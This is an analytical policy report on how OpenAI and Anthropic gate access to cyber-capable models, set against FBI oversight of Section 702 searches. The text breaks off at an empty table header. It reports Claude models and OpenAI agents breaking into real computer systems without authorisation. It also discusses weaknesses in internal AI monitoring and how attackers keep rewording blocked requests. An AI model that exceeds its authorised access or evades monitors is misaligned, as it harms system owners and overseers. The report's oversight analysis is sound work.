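| Part of the gate | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Individuals (Blue only), businesses and governments, after identity or business checks | Individuals (Defense only) and organisations, after identity or business checks |
| Stated reason | Description of intended work in the application | Description of intended work in the application, with evidence for higher tiers |
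| Approval | OpenAI, then the customer's administrator | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier, then usually the customer's administrator |
| Log | No retention period in the programme's guidance | Prompts and answers, normally for at least 30 days |
| Audit | Automated monitoring, with little public detail on human review | Automated monitoring, with human review of some flagged exchanges |
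| Sanction | Suspension or termination at OpenAI's discretion | Narrower access or removal at Anthropic's discretion |

### Who gets in

Someone applying to Anthropic as an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

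Red Team Access requires more evidence, preferably from sources Anthropic can check itself. A security testing firm can cite an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government and sets no target time for those reviews.

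Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over its access. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. OpenAI has a separate route for governments, limited to defensive work.

Both companies still have to trust much of what organisations tell them. Organisations applying to Anthropic "attest" that they have the required security controls, which for the higher tiers include background checks on staff. An in-house team that attacks its employer's systems must confirm that someone with authority over a system approves each test beforehand. The AI company will rarely be able to tell from a prompt whether anyone approved the test. The FBI has the same difficulty checking the purposes its agents state for their queries.

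OpenAI backs up its questions with a contract. An Albanian-language version of the application form, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, includes the legal terms in English. Under them, giving false information or failing to report a change is a material breach. Customers must also tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect misuse, and they are liable for third-party claims if someone uses their access in violation of the terms. A large bank would take these terms seriously, but a criminal who had set up a front company probably would not.

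Vetting can also exclude people who should have access. In a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing OpenAI's identity check but being refused access, with no way to escalate the decision. The researcher says Anthropic had approved them instantly. This is a single unverified complaint, and the researcher suspected a software bug, but it suggests that the two companies can reach different decisions about the same applicant.

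### Switching it on

When OpenAI or Anthropic approves an organisation, the organisation usually decides which of its staff get access. In Anthropic's higher tiers, an administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is less strict and applies automatically to every user on Anthropic's Team plan, a product for small organisations.

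OpenAI leaves the relaxed safeguards off until an administrator enables them, and in Codex, its coding tool, the user must also turn on a switch. With earlier models, a request from a customer's own software that didn't mention Daybreak could get the most permissive tier the customer had. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, such a request gets the standard safeguards. The FBI ended most of its accidental searches with a similar change in 2021. OpenAI's new default should prevent accidents too, but users still don't have to explain why they turned the safeguards down.

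The rules also change quickly. Under OpenAI's guidance from 21 November, customers with Blue access could use Astra only with standard safeguards. By 30 November, OpenAI let them use the more permissive Astra if their organisation also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red. Anyone judging whether a customer broke the rules would first have to work out which rules applied at the time.

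In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference, physical damage and any request that states a malicious intent. Some safeguards still apply to approved customers of either company, so a model may refuse a request that the user was entitled to make.

### Thirty days of prompts

Anthropic normally keeps customers' prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and the models' responses, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. A person looking for a jailbreak might send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, each of which looks unremarkable alone.

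Software does most of the reading of users' conversations at Anthropic. Staff cannot read stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, for example when the software has flagged something. The system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. This is a sensible precaution, since NSA analysts and police officers have used their work systems to look up their partners. The precaution works only if someone also reads the log, and Anthropic does not say who does.

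These logs contain the whole exchange, whereas an FBI query record mostly shows a search term and a reason. But the FBI must keep its records for at least five years. If investigators began to suspect in December that a customer had misused Mythos in September, the exchanges would normally be gone unless the software had flagged them at the time. Longer storage would have a drawback, because prompts can contain a company's source code or its clients' secrets.

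Some customers found even 30 days too long. Banks, law firms and hospitals may have rules on who can see their data, and many had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing. In September the company announced an alternative, which it developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and alerts the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the logs.

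At the start of December this system was not yet generally available. In the meantime, organisations already exempt from data retention could use the verified tiers for internal work without stored logs. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still applied to them, but the company gave up the ability to review a month of their requests, which it had called necessary for catching the most sophisticated attacks.

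OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem with Private Safety Processing. The system checks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow warning signal without revealing the text of the requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The data can stay on the customer's own systems, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted security model, without data retention must generally set up Private Safety Processing first.

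In the two designs, the warning goes to different people. OpenAI learns that something may be wrong but can't see what. Under Anthropic's system, the customer can see exactly what happened and decides what to do about it. That should work well when a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It is much less reassuring when the customer's own managers are responsible. In some towns, for example, the police chief who reviewed number-plate searches was also the one misusing them.

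### A hospital applies

Suppose a hospital's eight-person security team learns of a new flaw in the software that runs its patient records. The team wants an AI model to examine the server, assess whether the flaw is dangerous there, and check that the repair has worked. A public model would help the team read code and install a known fix, but it might refuse some of the testing.

A hospital administrator applies for Daybreak Blue by submitting a form that describes the team and its planned work. Persona, an identity-checking company, then emails the hospital's contact to verify that the hospital is real, and OpenAI makes its own checks, following the steps in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. If OpenAI approves, the administrator gets a welcome email, but must turn Blue on for the security staff before they can use it, and leave it off for everyone else. About ten minutes later,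 an analyst can open Codex, turn on the Daybreak switch and type her first request.

She doesn't need a lawyer's approval or a written justification. The model may help her confirm the repair but still refuse to build a working attack against the old version. To build one, the hospital would need Red, which requires stronger verification and a single sign-on system for staff. It could also hire a testing firm, but the firm would need more than ordinary Daybreak approval, which covers only internal work.

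The analyst may accidentally paste patient data into a prompt. Daybreak approval doesn't stop OpenAI from storing that data, so if the hospital wants zero retention, it has to arrange that separately, preferably before she starts.

Had the hospital chosen Anthropic's Defense Access instead, it would have had to promise that its staff would sign in with more than a password and replace their software access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic's software would then have scanned her requests. If it flagged one, an approved reviewer at Anthropic might have read the exchange. If it flagged nothing, the record would have been deleted after 30 days and no one would have asked what she was doing, whereas a lawyer and two auditors would have checked an FBI analyst's reasons.

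Once Anthropic's new system is available, the hospital could choose to keep the logs and receive the alerts itself. In a hospital with eight security staff, the person who investigates an alert may work beside the analyst who caused it, or may be that analyst.

### Biology

Approval for security work doesn't relax the safeguards on biology. Researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has its own restricted access for life scientists, including to GPT-Rosalind. The companies have published much more about how their cyber programmes work than about these.

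The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has proposed a framework for managed access to AI tools for biology. Only legitimate users would have access to the tools that could do serious harm, and other researchers would not face needless obstacles. Managed access to these tools would be harder to organise than access to Mythos, because university laboratories make many of the specialised ones and often publish them for anyone to download, and small laboratories have no department to verify users.

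### What defenders have gained

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has argued for "differential access" in cybersecurity, which means giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get, or giving them the tools earlier. Project Glasswing is a large practical test of this idea. Its members had Mythos Preview about two months before Anthropic released the first Fable model to the public.

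Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's own researchers had used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. They also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The developers of both programs have fixed these flaws, and Mozilla has used Mythos to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser.

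The totals come from the company that sells the model, but outsiders can check these claims far more easily than the NSA's claims about the value of its phone records, because a developer who receives a report can see whether the flaw is real. Once a flaw is confirmed, someone still has to write a fix, and every hospital that uses the software has to install the new version.

The results are better evidence for giving defenders access than for denying it to others, because the partners would presumably have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. The argument for restricting access is that attackers would also have used a public release to look for flaws, but nobody can measure how many attacks the two-month lead prevented.

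Anthropic has since tried to reach defenders who can't afford the model or lack the staff to use it. In August it announced $35 million in credits for open-source security and plans to build Mythos 5 into security products that companies already use (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

### Stolen accounts and borrowed access

In September Anthropic wrote that it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models over the previous few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some cases involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers. Anthropic did not say how many such cases there were, or whether any of the customers had verified access to its cyber tools.

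Vetting doesn't stop this kind of theft, because the thief uses the credentials of someone who has already passed. So the companies try to make accounts harder to steal. Individuals who want Daybreak must have a physical security key, which a thief can't copy by tricking them into typing a password. Anthropic limits software keys to seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, and from 15 December it will stop accepting them for Defense Access altogether. Anthropic also says that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring a customer's traffic, which is a problem for customers who want it to store nothing.

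OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from reselling their access or building it into products for others. Anthropic can remove participants who serve customers without its permission. But both make exceptions for selected partners. OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM and Cisco use its models in security products and in work for clients. In October Anthropic was accepting applications only from firms whose own staff run the model and hand over finished results. By December it was also considering some defensive products, as long as the customer couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

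These exceptions bring the benefits to organisations that would never manage to apply for access themselves. They also mean the AI company may know little about who ultimately gets the results. Anthropic's ban on customers seeing raw output is a reasonable safeguard, though it depends on the partner to enforce it.

Checking customers also does little about harm that no customer intended. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August OpenAI was investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI now monitors Astra for signs of such behaviour whenever the model uses tools for a customer.

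### What ends access

OpenAI can suspend or terminate a customer's access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety. It can also demand more documents or impose new conditions first. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company's programme terms include a scale of penalties like the FBI's or a way to appeal removal. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days.

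The programmes' public guidance gives no totals for applicants, refusals, violations or customers removed. It also omits the share of requests that reviewers have judged improper, the figure that let outsiders see the FBI's searches improve. Anthropic publishes its target review times and its limits on users, but these don't show how often the gate fails. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that vetting will not prevent all misuse, so there have presumably been some violations.

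## What pressures act on the companies that control access to AI, and who can check them?

OpenAI and Anthropic can each reject an applicant or cut off a customer on their own authority. Whether they do so when it goes against their interests depends partly on what they stand to lose. Both need revenue and the goodwill of the US government, and their own researchers also want to use the strongest models. Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have been able to examine the two companies much more closely, but they mostly study the models, and few look at who gets access.

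### Customers, rivals and shareholders

OpenAI can't easily afford to lose the banks and software firms that want its security models, because it spends about two dollars for every dollar it takes in. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

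Companies also face pressure not to delay releases. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between a leading lab's major releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. An extra month of safety checks would take up more than half of the 49 days.

In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed signs that competition was changing Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals and the loss of a safety promise. Anthropic had promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough, whatever its rivals did, and it dropped that promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), reprints the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying Mythos, blocking a wide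 range of biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier.

These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue, although Mowshowitz thinks other considerations forced several of them. But if a careful company must stay ahead of its rivals to do any good, it has a reason to relax any rule that would let one overtake it.

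Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same month. Investors usually press for growth, but the new shareholders will have almost no control. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), a trust whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders together hold 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else. This makes it easier for Anthropic to turn customers away, but it also leaves the new shareholders unable to stop the founders from giving too many customers access.

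OpenAI has a safety committee that can hold back a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and got no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The campaign found this encouraging but pointed out that the public knows little about when or why the committee acted. Kolter was also describing decisions to release a model, which are much rarer than decisions to give a customer access.

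### The Pentagon's objection

A powerful customer may object to any limits. Anthropic asked the Defense Department for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept restrictions, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which marks a supplier as a danger to national security.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was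 a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

That argument concerns the central requirement of structured access, which is that the developer keeps control of the model. The military has an understandable reason to dislike this, since commanders don't want a supplier to be able to change or switch off a tool during an operation. But if a customer receives a model that its developer can no longer influence, the developer's limits no longer apply and only the customer's own rules remain. For surveillance of Americans, those would be internal rules like the ones the FBI broke for years.

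The dispute may also affect what Anthropic feels able to refuse in future. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a company with this designation has little leverage when the government asks for "voluntary" access to its models.

### The government as gatekeeper

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give federal agencies access to certain models up to 30 days before any other trusted partner. A classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models the order covers.

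Early access is useful because agencies can look for dangerous abilities and protect their own networks before anyone else has the model. RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models, and objects mainly to the secret threshold. It contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials may demand documents or evaluate a model. RUSI also notes that companies have commercial reasons to cooperate, since being a trusted partner can help them win government contracts.

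Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic couldn't readily block only foreign nationals, so it suspended access for all its customers.

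The directive showed that someone outside an AI company can suspend access to a model within days. It was also crude, because it sorted people by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether they had misused anything. Security teams lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else. The directive included no middle course like Judge Walton's 2009 order on the NSA's phone records, which restricted searches but let collection continue.

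### Staff and unreleased models

An AI company's strongest model is often one that no customer can use. In mid-July Anthropic had an unreleased model, known as Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers.

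A strict gate for staff would slow an AI company's own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. But if the estimate is roughly right, making researchers wait for approval, as FBI analysts wait for a lawyer, would slow down the work that keeps Anthropic competitive.

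Anthropic monitors internal use mostly with software. According to an analysis of the risk report by the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the text that AI agents process passes through one of the main monitors at some point. A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. The monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents, and there are simple ways to disable it.

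The reviewers' speciality suggests they are looking mainly for bad behaviour by the model. An employee who used an unreleased model for a private purpose might not look unusual to them.

Outside testers have found further weaknesses. METR's *Updates* page reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, also found new vulnerabilities. The FBI's participants filter likewise became known only when outsiders looked beyond the logs.

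Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

### Open models a few months behind

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without applying to its developer. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models at the start of December. The gap is wider in security work, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

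If Epoch AI's figure applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April, anyone could have downloaded a model with similar abilities by about November. RUSI is more cautious, saying that closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of attack and that an attacker's skill and tools matter a great deal. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets.

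Open models are also cheap. By June, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged about $0.87 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that its V4-Pro model produced, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. A security firm that OpenAI turns away can therefore switch to a cheaper model that nobody monitors.

This is a good reason not to restrict abilities that open models already have. Refusing a hospital's request does little good if its attackers can download an equally capable model. It is a much weaker reason not to restrict the newest abilities, because defenders can fix a lot in six months. Project Glasswing's first partners found thousands of serious flaws in about two months. But a sensible restriction may become pointless within months, so the companies need to keep reviewing what they restrict, and they will have commercial reasons to decide that a restriction is no longer needed.

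### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

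OpenAI followed in mid-November and announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. New models appear about every seven weeks, so even a short delay could keep a warning from the public until the model it describes has been replaced.

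These arrangements are much better than what evaluators used to get. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI let three investigators on site to study how its agents had hacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they spent six days there instead of the planned two. OpenAI twice invited them back because the first data they received was too limited.

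Even preparing for outside scrutiny can help. In July, Anthropic reported three break-ins by Claude, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

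Some critics think METR is the wrong organisation to check AI companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that METR shares a building with staff of AI companies and admits that some of its people have strong social ties to them. METR accepts no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

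METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that these ties have not silenced it. The Justice Department's auditors had a similar conflict of interest and still reported many embarrassing violations. Gyges has a stronger case about authority, because METR can tell the public that Anthropic is taking a serious risk but can't make Anthropic stop.

### What METR found, and what it couldn't publish

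METR published its sharpest criticism five days after Anthropic announced the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk.

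They had read the unredacted version, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake.

This review took place under the older, more restrictive terms. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

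The next review relied on far more secret information. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where it held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Alongside the review, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's progress, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

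Deeper access unsurprisingly led to heavier redaction, because METR had seen more secrets. METR had also secured the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted information, but readers still can't check those findings.

Anthropic makes a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. Criminals could use details of its safeguards, and competitors could use details of its training methods and computing power. It also withheld specific weaknesses in its monitoring to keep them out of future models' training data, since a model could use them to avoid detection. Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

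METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance. OpenAI has used its rights over small matters too. In a review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had it delete a comparison between a published paper and an unpublished draft.

None of these reasons would justify withholding basic figures on access. Anthropic could publish how many Red Team applications it refused last month, or what share of sampled approvals an evaluator thought were mistaken, without helping an attacker or a competitor. METR's list of publications includes no audit of customer approvals. Its staff at Anthropic may be able to see the relevant records, but they have concentrated on the models and on how Anthropic monitors its own use of them.

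### What the law requires

The new American laws also say more about general safety than about access.

| Check | Main subject | Logs and approval decisions | Power to suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from models and internal use | No published audit | None |
| OpenAI's assessors | Scope agreed with each one | Depends on the scope | None |
| California and New York laws | Safety frameworks and serious incidents | Only indirectly | No; they rely on fines |
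| Illinois law | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Possibly, if the company's framework covers them | Not part of the audit |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | Unclear until standards appear | None; the accord is voluntary |
| Export controls | Foreign nationals' access | Not required | Yes, as in June 2026 |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will require similar frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

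A fine of that size equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue, though the publicity could hurt more. The reporting duties also begin only after a serious incident. If Anthropic approved a front company for Red Team Access and removed the company before it did any damage, Anthropic would probably have nothing to report. By comparison, the Justice Department's auditors report even an FBI analyst's mistyped email address to a court.

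The Illinois law could reach further. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. How much the auditors learn about access will probably depend on each company's safety framework. If the framework limits the strongest security models to verified organisations, an auditor could reasonably ask for a sample of approvals and check them. If it commits the company only to taking steps to prevent misuse, the auditor may accept a description of those steps. A company that expects an audit therefore has some incentive to keep its promises vague.

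The White House accord, which the companies signed in September, is voluntary but moves faster. Six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require auditors to examine access logs, which would make their work much more like the Justice Department's oversight of the FBI.

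The best argument for voluntary schemes is that they can start quickly. METR's staff had begun work under the new terms about a month after Amodei proposed them, whereas Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and its audits won't start until 2028. A leading company releasing a model every 49 days could bring out about ten in that time. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, told R&D World that rapid releases are why voluntary agreements are needed, because the agreements at least let someone measure the risks.

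Companies can abandon voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to slow down or stop. They can also try to change the law. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state AI law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. RUSI would prefer a common standard for access, partly because each company now has to negotiate with Washington on its own.

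## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which do not?

The FBI's rules governed its own employees, most of whom were trying to do their jobs properly. AI companies mostly control customers' access, and some customers will lie to get it. The FBI's remedies therefore carry over best to people who already have approved access, such as the security staff of a vetted bank or an AI company's own researchers. They are much weaker against a criminal posing as a security researcher.

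### Employees and customers

An FBI analyst who loses access to Section 702 data has nowhere else to get it. Auditors can also ask her to explain her searches. When lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division review a field office, they send questionnaires to the people who ran searches and interview them and their supervisors, according to the department's Office of the Inspector General. An AI company can ask a customer similar questions, but the customer may refuse to answer, perhaps because it owes its own clients confidentiality. The company can then do little except cut off access.

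A customer who loses access to one company's models can go to a rival company. Partly for this reason, *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) calls for a central reporting system through which AI companies could warn one another about dangerous users. Such a system would also make it harder to spread an attack over several models by asking each for a part that looks innocent. But a mistaken warning could shut an honest researcher out of every strong model at once, so the system would need a quick way to appeal.

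### Careless people and liars

Several of the FBI's best remedies, such as the opt-in switch and the required written reason, worked by making careless people stop and think. They won't stop a liar, who will turn on the switch and type a convincing reason.

AI companies already face people who work hard to get past their controls. Lawfare describes a Google report on attackers who obtain anonymous access to the most expensive models on an industrial scale.

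Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use, such as identifying account holders, limiting how fast they can send requests and filtering answers. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they hold up only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Ansari rated each method against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles, such as an ordinary user or someone who modifies the model. Answer filters were adequate against two of the twelve, partly adequate against five and inadequate against the other five. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but they suggest that a company should infer little from controls that work on honest customers.

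A written reason can still help against a liar if someone can check it. Anyone can easily claim to be doing "security testing", but one phone call could expose a false claim to be testing a named hospital's server under a contract signed on a particular date.

The FBI's experience applies more directly once a customer has access. Most staff at a vetted bank are honest but may mistype an address or point an AI agent at the wrong server. Safer defaults and clear rules should work about as well for them as they did at the FBI.

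### When one use is too many

An improper search invades someone's privacy. The FBI can repair some of the damage by deleting the results and keeping them out of its investigations, though it can't make an agent forget what he read. A single misuse of AI could cause far greater, irreversible harm, for example if a model helped someone start an epidemic. The FBI can tolerate a system in which auditors find many errors weeks later. An AI company can do the same for minor misuse, but it has to stop the most serious uses before the model answers.

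AI companies are better placed than the FBI to screen requests, because their software can read each one as it arrives and block the dangerous ones. RISAA ordered a study of whether the FBI's systems could even monitor compliance in near-real time, and the Director of National Intelligence delivered it in July 2025. An AI filter also has much more information about what the user wants, because a request to an AI model usually describes the task, while an FBI search term reveals almost nothing about why someone typed it.

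An attacker can keep rewording a blocked request until one version gets through. An FBI lawyer who had twice refused an agent's request would probably recognise it the third time, while a filter can detect the repetition only if the company keeps logs.

### Copies outside the gate

The FBI can limit who searches Section 702 data because nobody outside a few agencies has it, but an AI company can lose control over who uses a restricted model's abilities. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, lists three ways foreign or criminal groups could get those abilities: stealing the model, using its answers to train an imitation (distillation), or getting into someone's account. The paper adds that limiting a model to selected defenders makes those defenders and their contractors valuable targets.

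A gate can't restrict someone who already has a full copy of the model. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that someone may not even need a copy. If the model's code and training data are public, a competent person with enough computing power can build one that performs just as well.

The technology blog Educated Guesswork goes further, concluding that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI because open models are already good enough for many purposes. It recommends addressing the resulting harm instead. That makes sense for all but the newest capabilities.

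A compliance rate measures none of this. An AI company could truthfully report that all its customers obeyed the rules while criminals ran a stolen copy of the same model.

### Earlier comparisons

De Mello Barreto's commentary seems to be the closest earlier attempt to draw on existing monitoring law for AI access. It compares AI companies with banks, which must keep records on their customers and report certain transactions, and with internet companies, which must report any child sexual abuse material they find. Ansari also draws lessons from bank monitoring, and from drug-safety and aviation reporting.

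*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the control of AI chips with nuclear and chemical inspections, but warns that each analogy has significant limits. Nuclear inspectors' use of several kinds of evidence is particularly relevant here. They check a country's own accounts of its nuclear material, but they also take environmental samples and use satellite images, which are much harder for the country to falsify.

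Some writing that mentions both Section 702 and AI is about surveillance rather than access to AI. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, for example, warns about what agencies could do by running language models on the messages they have collected. Nobody seems to have used the FBI's query violations as evidence about access to AI itself. Their advantage as evidence is that the FBI's auditors counted them before and after particular changes, while the other comparisons mostly lack such counts.

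### Seven failures and how to test for them

Each row of this table starts with a problem in the FBI's controls. The tests assume that an AI company gives an outside evaluator test accounts and access to relevant logs. The evaluator can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous requests, such as asking for an attack on a dummy server.

| Failure at the FBI | AI counterpart | Control | Test an outsider could run |
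|---|---|---|---|
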